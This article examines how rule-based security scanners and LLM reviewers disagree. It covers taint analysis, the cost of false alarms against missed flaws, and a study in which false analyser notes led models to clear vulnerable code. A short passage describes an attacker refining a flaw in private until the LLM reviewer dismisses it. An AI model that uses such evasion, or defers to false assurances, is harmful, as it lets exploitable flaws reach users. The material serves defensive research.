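# When rule-based checks and language model judgments disagree in security scanning

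## What the two kinds of checker do and how their verdicts can combine

Security scanning is the automated search of source code, configuration files and other content for flaws or hostile material. Most scanning tools are deterministic detectors, which apply fixed rules, so the same version of a tool always gives the same result for the same input. Many teams now also run an LLM reviewer, which is a large language model that reads the same material and judges it. The two often disagree, and someone then has to decide which verdict to act on, usually without knowing the right answer.

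An alert is a single finding from a detector, before anyone has judged whether it is real. A false alarm, which much of the literature calls a "false positive", is an alert on something harmless. A miss, or false negative, is a real flaw that the pipeline fails to report. When an LLM reviewer judges an alert to be a false alarm, it dismisses the alert. If the flaw was real, this is a wrongful dismissal.

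### How a deterministic detector reaches its result

The simplest rules describe patterns of code that are suspicious wherever they occur, such as a password written into the source or a call that runs text as a shell command. The tool searches for these patterns in the program's text or parsed structure. This is fast and takes little compute, but it is imprecise, because a rule that matches every shell call also matches the harmless ones.

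Most tools for static application security testing (SAST), which searches source code for flaws without running it, go further and track how data moves through the code. In *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities*, Hermann, Peldszus and Berger (2026) surveyed 246 analysers from the research literature and found that 169 use data-flow analysis, while 40 use pattern matching. Data-flow analysis checks whether data that an attacker controls can reach a place where it does harm. The place where the data enters, such as a form field or a request header, is called the source, and the dangerous place, such as a database query or a shell command, is called the sink. The analyser marks data from a source as tainted and tracks it from variable to variable. Rules in Semgrep, a widely used scanner, can also list propagators, which are library calls that pass taint on, and sanitizers, which make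 data safe and remove the mark. The analyser raises an alert when it finds a path from source to sink with no sanitizer on it.

Taint tracking extends plain value tracking by also following data that depends on the original value. GitHub's *About data flow analysis*, part of the manual for its analyser CodeQL, gives the example `y = x + 1`. The variable `y` no longer holds the value of `x`, but it still depends on `x`, so the taint passes to `y`. CodeQL can run this search within single functions or across the whole program. GitHub notes that the wider search is more powerful but less precise and much slower.

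Malware scanners check whether a file is hostile. A signature identifies known malware by a hash of the whole file or by a distinctive run of bytes or text inside it. A reputation check looks up the file's hash, its publisher or the domains it contacts in a database of earlier sightings. Both work well on whatever has already been catalogued and poorly on anything new, since changing a single byte gives a file a new hash. A reputation check is also deterministic only for a given state of the database, which changes from day to day. A team can therefore reproduce a result only if it has recorded that state as well as the version of the tool.

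Data-flow tools over-report because they cannot compute an exact answer. GitHub's manual lists obstacles such as library functions whose source is missing, calls whose target depends on what happens at run time, and several variables that point to the same piece of memory. So the tools approximate, and they tend to report doubtful cases. *ZeroFalse* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2025) explains that SAST tools often assume every path through the code is possible, so that they miss fewer real flaws even if they raise more false alarms. According to Semgrep's *data flow overview*, its engine considers paths that can never run, does not track individual elements of arrays and other data structures, and will produce both false positives and false negatives.

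Other flaws are beyond the reach of rule-based checking. Hermann and colleagues found that many analysers can't handle code that a program generates while running, and that tool builders pay little attention to insecure design and misconfiguration. *Source Code Analysis Tools*, a guide from the non-profit software security foundation OWASP, also lists authentication and access control as hard to check automatically. A general rule can match a dangerous call, but it doesn't include facts specific to one program, such as that only administrators should be able to open a certain page.

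### A false alarm worked through

Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Sifting the Noise*, take apart a program on which these approximations go wrong. It is case BenchmarkTest00171 of the OWASP Benchmark, a set of 2,740 small Java web programs with known answers. In outline:

```
param = text from a request header    (source)
map["keyA"] = "a_Value"
map["keyB"] = param
bar = map["keyA"]
run the shell command: echo + bar     (sink)
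```

The attacker controls `param`, which the program stores in a map under the key `keyB`. The program then builds a shell command from the value under `keyA`, which is a harmless constant, so nothing the attacker sends can reach the command. CodeQL still reports a shell command that "depends on a user-provided value", and Semgrep also warns of command injection.

Neither tool tracks which key holds which value. Once tainted data enters the map, both treat anything read from the map as tainted. If the programmer had read `keyB` instead, the flaw would be real, and tools that ignore keys would raise the same alert. The alert therefore doesn't show whether the value read is actually tainted, which anyone reading the code can easily see. This is the best argument for having an LLM review a scanner's alerts.

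The benchmark's known answers can also be used to score a tool's precision (the share of reported items that are real) and recall (the share of real items that the tool reports). Xiong and Zhang report that CodeQL had a precision of 60.3% and a recall of 97.0%. Joern, another open-source analyser, had a precision of 54.7% and a recall of 8.2% with its small default rule set. It raised few false alarms mainly because it raised few alerts.

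Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of items that are flawed. In the OWASP Benchmark that share is 51.6%, far higher than in ordinary code. CodeQL flagged 68.2% of the benchmark's safe programs. If it flagged safe and flawed items at the same rates in a codebase where 1% of items are flawed, only about 1.4% of its alerts would be real. The true figure should be higher, because ordinary safe code is seldom built to fool a scanner. Still, precision measured on a benchmark where about half the items are flawed will not carry over to a real repository.

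The terms "precision" and "recall" can also mislead. Some studies of alert triage, including Xiong and Zhang's work on real-world alerts, treat false alarms as the class to be found. Precision is then the share of dismissed alerts that were false alarms, and recall is the share of false alarms that the reviewer dismissed. A reviewer can therefore have high recall and still dismiss many alerts about real problems.

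### What an LLM reviewer receives and returns

In the simpler set-up, the model answers in one pass, using the material the pipeline supplies. In Iranmanesh and colleagues' system, for example, the prompt for each CodeQL alert contains the class of weakness, the alert message, the relevant slice of code, the annotated path from source to sink, and a rubric of 10 to 20 short rules for that weakness. The model must reply in a fixed JSON format that includes a high, medium or low confidence level.

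An agent works in a loop, with the model choosing each step based on the result of the last. It has tools for opening files, searching the repository and running small calculations. Xiong and Zhang studied 256 cases in which an agent correctly dismissed an alert that the same model, answering in one pass, had upheld. The agent took a median of 11 steps and opened a median of two files. In one case, the file name in an operation flagged as dangerous seemed to come from the user. The agent opened a helper class and found that the method supplying the name always returned the same constant.

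A reviewer may also get only the code and an instruction to look for vulnerabilities, with no alert. It then returns its own findings.

In all these forms the verdict can change from one run to the next. A model writes its answer one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, normally drawing each from a probability distribution. Setting the "temperature" to zero makes it take the most probable token every time, which should remove the randomness. Answers from commercial services still vary, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the main reason. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the batch size changes how the hardware splits up its sums. Floating-point addition can give slightly different totals when the order of the numbers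 changes. If two tokens are nearly tied, this difference can change which one the model picks, and the later tokens depend on that choice.

Teams that host their own model can use serving software, such as SGLang, that removes this source of variation. This only makes the verdicts repeatable for identical input. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which small edits that preserved the code's meaning changed a model's verdict.

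How large the variation looks depends on what one counts. In *The History Is the Detector*, Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built at IBM, in which fixed rules list suspicious call sites and an LLM agent judges each one. They ran it ten times on one version of Pillow, a Python image library, with the same small model and the same 8,115 candidates. The verdict was identical in all ten runs for 93.1% of candidates. But each run reported between 125 and 147 flaws, and of the 243 different locations reported across all ten runs, only 56 appeared in every run. The two results differ because nearly all candidates are harmless and easy to clear, and the verdicts vary mostly among the few that somebody would have to act on. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) tested models from several vendors and found that none gave consistent results over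 three identical rounds.

### Four outcomes and a fifth

Two checkers can each flag or pass an item, so their verdicts can combine in four ways. A fifth row covers cases where a reviewer gives no usable verdict.

| Detector | LLM reviewer | If the reports are right | If they are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | Flags | A real flaw, found twice | An error that both share, or two reports about different things |
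| Flags | Passes | A false alarm, correctly dismissed | A wrongful dismissal, or a flaw the model overlooked |
| Passes | Flags | A flaw that no rule covers | A flaw that does not exist |
| Passes | Passes | Clean code | A miss by both |
| Either | Indeterminate | No conclusion yet | The pipeline records the item as clean |

A scanner and an agent can both call code vulnerable but mean different problems, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Xiong and Zhang found that agents that wrongly upheld alerts about weak encryption had often focused instead on a line that printed error details to the web page. Whether two reports count as agreement also depends on the matching rule. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) credited a model with a match if it named the same type of vulnerability anywhere in the program. Wu and colleagues required the same file and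 enclosing function when they scored tools against known flaws.

Tal and colleagues, who work for the security company Snyk, compared five configurations of Anthropic's Claude models with Snyk's own scanner on ten small JavaScript applications. Their test includes examples of the two mixed rows. In the largest application, the best model configuration reported none of the scanner's path-traversal findings in any of its five runs. (A path traversal lets an attacker steer a file operation outside its intended folder.) Because Snyk's own output was the reference set, this shows that the model and the scanner disagreed, but not which was right.

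Some reports came only from the models. In one application, all 25 model runs reported SQL injection, the insertion of database commands through user input, in a function called `dbQuery`. They were wrong, because the function only logs its text and returns an empty list, with no database involved. In another application, all 25 runs reported SQL injection in a delete function that inserts an identifier directly into a database command. This report was probably correct. Snyk's scanner had not flagged the function, and the researchers acknowledged that this was probably a gap in their product. Rerunning the scan would not have distinguished these two cases, but it does reveal findings that the models report inconsistently. Of 161 distinct extra findings, 80 appeared in only one run out of five.

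The hardest outcome to study is when both kinds of checker miss a flaw, because there is nothing to examine until somebody discloses it. Wu and colleagues got round this by running five LLM-based scanning configurations, two of them their own rule-and-agent system, on an old version of the encryption library wolfSSL that contained 64 flaws its makers disclosed later. Together, the five configurations missed 21 of them. Four of those were in hand-written assembly code and a header file that none of the tools could parse. In another, the code reused a nonce, a number that must never repeat, across successive encrypted records. No single call in such code is wrong, so a rule that matches dangerous calls cannot detect the flaw.

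Indeterminate results include refusals, timeouts, truncated readings, parsing errors and plain "uncertain" answers. They are usually few and easily lost. Wu and colleagues' ten runs each produced between 4 and 19 "unknown" verdicts, and two runs left 21 and 7 candidates with no verdict. In Iranmanesh and colleagues' tests, one model with a short context window failed on 14 calls because the input was too long; tighter code extraction reduced the failures to seven. A pipeline that stores only "flaw" or "no flaw" must record these results as one or the other, and "no flaw" is less likely to be noticed. Detectors can fail in the same way. According to Semgrep's manual, its data-flow engine ignores constructs it does not support and continues without an error, so the output for skipped code looks the same as the output for clean code.

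### Four ways to connect them

The most common arrangement in research on triage is a filter, in which the detector runs first and an LLM reviewer judges its alerts. This can raise precision, but it cannot raise recall and may lower it. Xiong and Zhang's best agent on the OWASP Benchmark wrongly dismissed 22% of the real flaws. A filter reveals disagreement only when the model rejects an alert, because the model never sees what the detector missed. Wu and colleagues could measure how many flaws never reached the model on Pillow, because the old version they scanned contained 21 flaws that became public later. Only five reached the LLM. The rules had not listed 14 of the others, and a preliminary filter of fixed checks had removed two. Over ten runs the model reported four of its five at least once, but more runs could not have recovered the 16 it never received.

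Tal and colleagues ran both checkers in parallel on the same code. Unlike the filter, this arrangement also gets the model's verdict on code that no rule flagged. Disagreements then show up in both directions, and the model may catch flaws that no rule describes. Only flaws that both checkers miss stay hidden. The drawbacks are a second set of unverified reports and the matching problem described above.

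In the third arrangement, the LLM supplies the analyser with knowledge instead of judging individual findings. SemTaint, for instance, works out the taint specifications that CodeQL needs for each software package, which describe how tainted data enters, moves through and leaves the package's functions. IRIS and LLift also combine model reasoning with static analysis. Once a team has frozen the specifications, the scan is repeatable again, but there is no second verdict to compare with the analyser's. If the model wrongly lists a function as a sanitizer, the alerts that depend on it stop appearing, and nobody sees a disagreement. To find such errors, a team would have to run the analyser with and without the model's additions and compare the results.

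Finally, the LLM can make the final decision on what several scanners flag. In Xiong and Zhang's main experiment, a program went to the agent if any of four scanners flagged it. This rule sent the agent 1,303 of the benchmark's 1,325 safe programs. Three of the scanners, CodeQL, Semgrep and SonarQube, agreed on 710 of these false alarms, so a majority vote among the scanners would have upheld more than half of them. Scanners built on similar approximations make similar mistakes, so a reviewer that works differently would help more here than a fifth scanner. If the pipeline keeps each scanner's raw output with the final verdict, users can see where the scanners disagree with each other and where the model overrules them. The agent still doesn't examine flaws that all four scanners miss.

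## The cost of a false alarm and the cost of a missed flaw

When an LLM reviewer filters a scanner's alerts, people spend less time on false alarms, but the model also dismisses some real flaws. A team that wants the model to close alerts on its own has to weigh the time saved against the flaws missed. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied alerts at the Chinese technology company Tencent, measuring how much human time they take and how many real flaws several LLM set-ups would have dismissed.

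### What Tencent pays for a false alarm

Tencent runs its own static analyser, BkCheck, on every change developers submit. A developer examines each alert, and a second person re-examines every alert the developer rejects. The researchers interviewed five developers and code reviewers, who estimated that each round of review takes about 10 minutes. An alert therefore takes about 10 to 20 minutes to review, and false alarms take the longest because they go through both rounds.

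The researchers collected alerts on Tencent's advertising software from September 2024 to June 2025. They kept the three most common types: null pointer dereferences (the program tries to use a pointer that doesn't point to anything), divisions by zero, and out-of-bounds accesses (the program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it). After they removed duplicates, deprecated code and records with missing context, 433 alerts remained. Tencent's reviewers had judged 328 of them false and 105 real. At the interviewees' rates, that is about 127 hours of work.

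Du and colleagues gave the alerts to four models, ran each query three times and took the majority verdict. With a basic prompt, the models dismissed 26% to 52% of the false alarms, but also 16% to 38% of the real flaws. LLM4PFA got the best results. It uses static analysis to extract the conditions that must hold for the flagged path to run, and an LLM agent then reads the surrounding code to judge whether those conditions can hold.

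| Model used in LLM4PFA | False alarms dismissed | Recall | Real flaws dismissed, of 105 | Share of dismissals that were real | Cost and time per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 94% | 88% | 13 | 4% | $0.12, 16.7 s |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 86% | 15 | 5% | $0.0025, 58.3 s |
| Qwen-3-Coder | 98% | 79% | 22 | 6% | $0.0056, 16.1 s |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 75% | 26 | 7% | $0.020, 12.6 s |

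The study reports that the hybrid removes 94% to 98% of false alarms with high recall. But the two models that reached 98% had the lowest recall and dismissed more than a fifth of the real flaws. Claude Opus 4 came closest to the 90% recall that the researchers say companies expect. Because the test had only 105 real flaws, sampling error alone could put its true recall anywhere from about 80% to 93%. The researchers conclude that the hybrid could replace one of the two rounds of review, but that some human checking has to stay.

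Across the set-ups with measured costs, each verdict cost $0.0011 to $0.12 and took 2.1 to 109.5 seconds. Even at the highest price, judging all 433 alerts would cost about $52, which is so little compared with the cost of the reviewers' time that the calculation below leaves it out.

Almost every method did best on division-by-zero alerts, where the patterns are simple. Results were worst on null pointer alerts, because many of the false alarms depend on complicated conditions. The alerts that every method misjudged were in functions that averaged 95.6 more lines and 21 more conditional statements than the dataset's mean. The models also made mistakes on pointer manipulation and deeply nested data structures.

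The results may not carry over to other companies. The code came from one business line and was mostly C and C++. The researchers dropped alerts that the reviewers could not settle, which were probably among the hardest. They say the good results partly reflect BkCheck itself, since most of its warnings involve only a short stretch of code. Their filtering also changed the share of false alerts, which matters a good deal for deciding when to close an alert. That share was above 90% before they removed records with missing code and 76% in the final dataset.

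### When closing an alert pays

Suppose the LLM reviewer has dismissed an alert and a person could still check it. Let c be the cost of that check, L the loss if the flaw is real and nobody deals with it, and p the share of dismissed alerts that are real. Closing the alert saves c every time and loses L in a share p of cases. On average, then, closing pays when

```
p × L < c
```

and the break-even loss is c / p.

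A team can work out p from three other quantities. Let b be the base rate among the alerts, d the share of false alarms that the reviewer dismisses, and m the share of real flaws that it dismisses. Real flaws that the reviewer dismisses make up b × m of all alerts, and false alarms that it dismisses make up (1 − b) × d. So

```
p = (b × m) / (b × m + (1 − b) × d)
```

Suppose a reviewer dismisses 95% of false alarms and 5% of real flaws, and a human review costs $15 (ten minutes at $90 an hour). *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) uses the same hypothetical price. In Tencent's dataset, this reviewer would dismiss about 312 false alarms and 5 real flaws, so p is about 1.7% and the break-even loss is about $900. If a typical missed flaw costs more than that, someone should look at the dismissed alerts.

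If 10,000 alerts have a base rate of 1%, the same reviewer dismisses 9,405 false alarms and 5 of the 100 real flaws. The value of p is then about 0.05%, and the break-even loss is about $28,000 per missed flaw. Closing the dismissed alerts saves about $141,000 in review costs, which equals the loss from five missed flaws at the break-even amount.

The assumed 5% is lower than the rates researchers have observed. LLM4PFA dismissed 12% to 25% of the real flaws, and Xiong and Zhang's best agent dismissed 22% on the OWASP Benchmark. At Tencent, 4% to 7% of the dismissed alerts were real flaws, which lowers the break-even loss on that dataset to between about $210 and $375. A team can learn its own p only by having people re-examine a sample of closed alerts.

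A low m does not guarantee a low p. Claude Opus 4, prompted to reason step by step without the static analysis, dismissed only 6% of the real flaws. But it also dismissed only 25% of the false alarms, so 7% of the alerts it dismissed were real flaws, the same share as for the GPT-4o hybrid. A closed alert would be equally likely to be a real flaw in either set-up, though Claude would miss about 6 flaws in total and the hybrid about 26.

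An LLM's explanation can also make an alert cheaper for a person to check. Du and colleagues report that such explanations cut the time needed from about 10 minutes to about 3. At $90 an hour, a check then costs $4.50, and the break-even loss in the first example falls from $900 to about $270. This weakens the case for closing alerts without checking them.

L is the hardest number to estimate because it averages over flaws that attackers exploit and flaws that nobody ever finds. The $15 covers only the first look. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) separately counts the cost of validating a report, establishing its impact, preparing a fix and getting it through the recipient's own review. A team would pay for most of that work on a real flaw anyway, so it should subtract the repair cost from L.

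The formula also assumes that a person who looks at a real flaw always recognises it and gets it fixed. If that happens only half the time, a check is worth half as much and the break-even loss doubles.

### The same reviewer in different queues

Written as odds, the formula separates the reviewer from the queue of alerts it works on:

```
p / (1 − p) = b / (1 − b) × m / d
```

The factor m / d depends on the reviewer. In the example it is 0.05 / 0.95, so a dismissal divides the odds that an alert is real by 19. The odds before the dismissal, b / (1 − b), depend on the queue. They are about 1 to 3 in Tencent's dataset and 1 to 99 at a base rate of 1%. If a missed flaw costs $10,000, closing a dismissed alert costs about $5 on average in the 1% queue, well below the $15 cost of a review, but about $166 in Tencent's mix.

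Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, described the same effect for tools that detect computer break-ins. He assumed a site that logs a million records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. With so few intrusions, the absence of an alarm is almost always correct, even if the detector is poor. A low p can therefore result more from the scarcity of real flaws in the queue than from the reviewer's skill. At a base rate of 1%, a reviewer that dismissed every alert would be right 99% of the time, and closing them all would save money as long as a missed flaw cost less than $1,500. Du and colleagues found that LineVul, an older machine-learning detector, rejected every alert and still scored 76% accuracy.

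Extra recall is also harder to justify when defects are rare. *The More the Better?* (2026) compared a team of LLM agents with a single agent at finding defects in financial memos. The team caught more defects but raised more false alarms. At the memos' defect rate, using the team was worthwhile if a missed defect was more than 0.4 to 1.3 times as harmful as a false alarm. At defect rates of 5% to 1%, that threshold was roughly 10 to 60 times higher.

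A team therefore needs to know what share of the alerts in its own queue are real, and published figures are a poor substitute. Help Net Security's *91% noise* describes a test by Ghost Security, a start-up that sells AI-driven scanning. The company scanned nearly 3,000 public repositories for SQL injection, command injection and arbitrary file upload. It counted 180 of the 2,116 alerts as real and the rest, just over 91%, as false.

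An alert counted as real only if running code could reach the flagged line, a user controlled the input, and no other safeguard made the flaw harmless. Dangerous code that nothing currently reaches therefore counted as a false alarm, even though a later change could expose it. An LLM checked each alert against these conditions, and human analysts made the final decision. Because an LLM helped produce the labels, they are weak evidence of how accurate LLM triage is.

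Most of the false alerts behind the 91% figure were command injection alerts in Python programs built on the Flask framework. Of these 1,166 alerts, only six were real. Without this group, the false share drops to 82%. Ghost Security's (2025) press release gives the figure as "over 80%" and widens the category to alerts that were false "or non-actionable". The time saving is also doubtful. Help Net Security reports that AI-assisted triage saved over 350 hours, at about 10 minutes per manual review. But all 2,116 reviews would take only 353 hours at that rate, so the estimate leaves almost no time for the analysts who made the final calls.

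*How SonarQube minimizes false positives in code analysis below 5%* gives a very different false-alarm rate, 3.2%. It was written by Kapur, a marketing executive at Sonar, which makes and sells the scanner. The figure covers only the more than 137 million issues on which users gave feedback in 2025, and SonarQube reports ordinary quality problems, such as unused variables, as well as security flaws. It can't be compared with Ghost Security's figure, and neither is a sound value for another team's base rate.

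Some counts measure what developers did rather than whether the flaw was real. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* defines an "effective false positive" as any report on which developers take no positive action, even if it describes an actual fault that they misunderstood. *A Large-Scale Collection Of (Non-)Actionable Static Code Analysis Reports* (2025) treats every warning that developers never addressed as non-actionable, whatever the reason. These definitions suit a study of whether people find a tool useful, but they would make p too low in the break-even formula, because a real flaw can cause a loss even if everyone ignored the alert. In one week in 2009, Google's engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings from a Java analyser. They filed bug reports for 44% and fixed 16%, so the apparent base rate is almost three times as high when measured by bug reports as when measured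 by fixes.

The table below applies the example reviewer, with its 95% and 5% rates and the $15 review, to the queues described so far.

| Queue | Base rate | p | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent, out-of-bounds accesses | 41% | 3.5% | $430 |
| Tencent, all three types | 24% | 1.7% | $900 |
| Tencent, divisions by zero | 12% | 0.7% | $2,100 |
| Ghost Security, all alerts | 8.5% | 0.5% | $3,100 |
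| Hypothetical queue | 1% | 0.05% | $28,000 |
| Ghost Security, Flask command injection | 0.5% | 0.03% | $55,000 |

The break-even loss varies fivefold between types of flaw even within Tencent's dataset, so a single rule for a whole scanner will be too strict for some alerts and too lax for others. The table also uses constant error rates for the reviewer, although these rates varied by type of flaw at Tencent.

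The base rate can also change over time within one codebase. Chou (2005) pointed out in *False positives over time* that developers fix real defects and leave false alarms in the code, so false alarms accumulate. An old backlog should therefore have a lower base rate than alerts on new code. Similarly, in a survey at Google, developers called 74% of the issues flagged at compile time real problems, but only 21% of those found in code already checked in. A team that tests its reviewer on the backlog and then lets it close alerts on new code may be taking a much larger risk than it measured.

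Ranking reports also saves fewer inspections when more of the queue consists of real flaws. *Learning to Triage Vulnerability Reports from Program Analysis* (2025) studied a queue of reports on Node.js packages in which 56% of the reports were exploitable. An analyst following an LLM's ranking needed 74 inspections to find 90% of the exploitable ones, compared with an expected 107 in random order. With a perfect ranking, the analyst would still have needed 61.

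### Alert fatigue

People who have read many false alarms in a row tend to examine the next alert less carefully or skip it. Because of this alert fatigue, a false alarm does more harm than wasting the minutes spent on it. *Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools* (Wadhams, Izurieta and Reinhold, 2024) reviewed 89 papers and found that over two-thirds named false positives as a recurring problem, nearly twice as many as named poor output, the next most common complaint. Some of the papers described developers who gradually stopped using their tools.

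Axelsson expected the same of security staff. At his hypothetical site, even if a detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged only one harmless record in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be right. He wrote that by then nobody would care when the alarm went off. The 2% figure is his prediction rather than a measurement. Google tolerates far fewer false alarms. Checks shown during code review may produce at most 10% effective false positives, and the team that runs the review platform switches off analysers that exceed this limit until somebody improves them.

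People read alerts more carefully when a larger share of them are real, so an LLM filter has a benefit that the break-even formula leaves out. The size of this benefit also depends on the base rate. In Tencent's mix, the example reviewer would pass on about 116 alerts, of which 86% would be real. From the 10,000 alerts with a base rate of 1%, it would pass on 590, and only 16% of those would be real, so people would still see mostly false alarms in the queue where dismissals are safest.

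Researchers disagree about how much false alarms bother developers. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a survey of the field, cites a study by Christakis and Bird in which developers at Microsoft were willing to accept some missed flaws in return for far fewer false alarms. Ami, Moran and colleagues (2023), in *False negative*, interviewed 20 practitioners and found that nearly all would rather accept more false alarms in return for fewer missed flaws. Some would tolerate 80% false alarms or more, provided the tool also found real flaws.

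The two findings are easier to reconcile given that false alarms take up developers' time, while missed flaws mostly harm the company and its customers. Ami and colleagues recruited interviewees through their own networks and from respondents to a survey about security tools, so the interviewees probably cared more than most about missed flaws. Even so, one gave up on scanners that reported only false alarms, and another told his employer that a tool with 80% false alarms was a waste of time.

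The interviewees named modest trade-offs. A developer in healthcare would accept five false alarms to avoid one miss, which at $15 a review puts the cost of a miss at $75. An engineer who worked on car sensors would accept ten, but he also said that a single flaw had cost his company a couple of million dollars after managers decided that a minor fix didn't need the usual static analysis. If L were $2 million, closing an alert would pay only if fewer than one in 133,000 dismissals were wrong, a far lower error rate than that of any queue in the table.

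Fatigue also makes human review less reliable. An interviewee who worked on law enforcement software warned that people dismiss new problems because they resemble old false alarms. The formula assumes that human reviewers make no mistakes, which is least realistic in queues where false alarms are most common. This strengthens the case for closing alerts automatically in those queues. Fatigue is also a reason to measure how many real flaws human reviewers miss before holding the LLM to a stricter standard.

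### Shared mistakes and chosen ones

The formula treats each dismissal as independent. But if the model is wrong about one helper function, it may dismiss every alert that depends on that function. The average number of misses can be the same as for scattered errors, but the team then goes many months without a miss, followed by a group of related flaws that one attacker can exploit together. A company that could absorb an occasional $5,000 loss might not survive fifty such losses at once.

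A second reviewer also helps less when both reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a team closes an alert only if two reviewers, each with the example's error rates, both dismiss it. If their errors were independent, they would both dismiss only 0.25% of the real flaws, and the break-even loss in Tencent's mix would rise from $900 to about $17,000. If they always made the same mistakes, the break-even loss would stay at $900.

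Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agree substantially even when both are wrong, and that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer. These tests did not involve code, but they are a reason to measure how often two reviewers miss the same flaws before multiplying their error rates as if they were independent. Running one model three times, as Du and colleagues did, reduces random variation but does not correct the model's consistent mistakes.

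An attacker who can submit code to a project and has access to the same model can also test versions of a flaw in private until the model dismisses the alert. For that alert, p is close to 1 whatever the queue's base rate, so closing it saves money only if the flaw would cost less than the $15 review. The loss is likely to be well above average because the attacker already intends to use the flaw.

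Ami and colleagues asked their interviewees about developers who deliberately get code past a scanner. Most thought this was realistic but unlikely to do serious harm, partly because colleagues review the code. One said that a member of a six-person team would do it, and another described a team under heavy pressure to bypass the checks and get approval from the security group. Closing alerts automatically removes one of the human checks that the more confident interviewees relied on. When a team has no reason to trust the people who wrote the code, an average p from past alerts puts no upper limit on the risk.

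## What to show the language model before it judges

The error rates in the break-even formula depend on both the model and what the prompt contains besides the code. A pipeline can show the LLM reviewer the detector's findings before it judges, show them after it has given its own verdict, or leave them out. A correct finding can direct the model to the right line. But if the model goes along with a wrong finding, it fails to catch the detector's mistake.

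### True and false notes about the same code

*Trusting the Tool* kept the code and the task fixed and changed only the analyser's notes in the prompt. The study ran 16,572 audits with eleven model configurations from four vendors, using 916 pairs from PrimeVul, a dataset that matches vulnerable C and C++ functions from open-source projects with their patched versions. In each audit, the model was asked to judge the code "vulnerable" or "safe".

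The researchers wrote their own analyser so that they would know which notes were true. For each risky operation in a function, such as an array access or a division, the notes list the conditions that hold on every path to it, and any guarantee that is missing, such as a lower limit on an index. There were six conditions:

- no notes
- all the true notes
- only the true notes about operations near the security fix
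- only true notes about other operations
- for vulnerable versions, false assurances that the missing check exists
- for patched versions, false alarms that a check is missing

Anyone could refute the false notes by reading the function. One cited a check of `pps_id >= 0` on line 12, but that line contains only `return -1;`.

True notes helped very little. The full set raised accuracy by 2 points, with a confidence interval from about −3 to +7. Notes about operations near the fix raised it by 4 to 6 points, but this gain was not statistically significant, and notes about other operations did not raise it at all. In an earlier trial on short Python programs, the researchers checked 337 statements that a model made about program structure and found no errors. A description of a short function's structure therefore adds little to what the model already gets from the code.

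The researchers compared false notes with true notes about the same operations to isolate the effect of falsehood. Deepseek-chat detected 75% of 83 vulnerable functions with true notes but 64% with false assurances, which made it miss ten functions it had otherwise detected and detect one it had otherwise missed. Four of the seven models that the researchers added later lost 13 to 19 percentage points. Notes that raised false alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any configuration. They helped deepseek-chat, which correctly cleared 79% of the patched functions instead of 67%.

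The 11-point drop probably overstates how much false assurances lower detection compared with showing no notes. On a vulnerable function, the true notes correctly warn about the missing check, and the false version replaces that warning. Deepseek-chat's detection was about 6 points higher with the true notes than with none, so the drop compared with no notes may be only about 5 points.

The models' written answers suggest why false alarms and false assurances have such different effects. Deepseek-chat disputed the note in 80% of its answers to false alarms but in only 28% of its answers to false assurances. When wrongly told that a check was missing, the model typically went to the line, found the check and cleared the function, but when wrongly told that the check existed, it more often repeated this as fact and moved on.

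The model could have caught most of the false assurances. When asked in a separate call to check each claim against the code, the same model refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. But it refuted every false assurance in only 36 of 57 functions, compared with 48 for false alarms, perhaps because it is harder to establish that a check is absent than to find one.

In the same test, deepseek-chat also refuted 45% of the true concerns. A missing guarantee is not always a flaw, since another function may do the check, but a model that refutes correct warnings this often could easily dismiss real alerts if a team uses it to filter them.

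### Measuring the pull in each direction

Accuracy is a poor measure of deference, which here means how far a verdict moves towards what the tool's output asserts. A model that flags almost every function has little room to move when it gets a false alarm, and it also loses few detections to a false assurance. The researchers therefore used a direction-aware measure:

```
assurance shift = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)
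                  (on vulnerable versions)
alarm shift     = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)
                  (on patched versions)
asymmetry       = assurance shift − alarm shift
```

A shift of +1 means the false notes turned every verdict towards their claim, and a negative shift means they turned verdicts away from it on balance. The asymmetry is zero if the model follows both kinds of false note equally, as it would if notes only changed how readily it flags code.

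The researchers devised this measure after seeing results from four configurations, where the mean asymmetry was +0.13. They then wrote down the hypothesis, froze the analysis script and ran seven new models. The mean asymmetry across the new models was +0.16 (confidence interval +0.10 to +0.24), and it was positive for six of them. The registration was internal, so no outside party can confirm its date.

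A positive asymmetry can arise because models defer to false assurances or because false alarms backfire. In the seven new models, false assurances moved verdicts towards "safe" by 0.11 on average and false alarms moved them away from "vulnerable" by 0.06, so most of the asymmetry came from deference. In the first four configurations, the figures were 0.03 and 0.10, so most of it came from false alarms backfiring. A team that measures its own reviewer should look at the two shifts separately.

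The size of the effect also varies between samples. On 300 new pairs, deepseek-chat lost 6 points when given false assurances, a drop that was no longer statistically significant, while qwen-plus, which had seemed unaffected, lost 11. With the samples pooled, each model lost 8 points.

Each of these audits covered a single function, at most 150 lines long in most of the study and at most 300 in one set. The models could not open other files or run anything, and the researchers had switched off reasoning for nine of the eleven configurations. An agent with access to the repository could check more claims, but it would also encounter more claims that cannot be settled by reading one function. The researchers invented the false notes, so the study does not measure how often a production analyser gives a false assurance.

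### Getting the model to check

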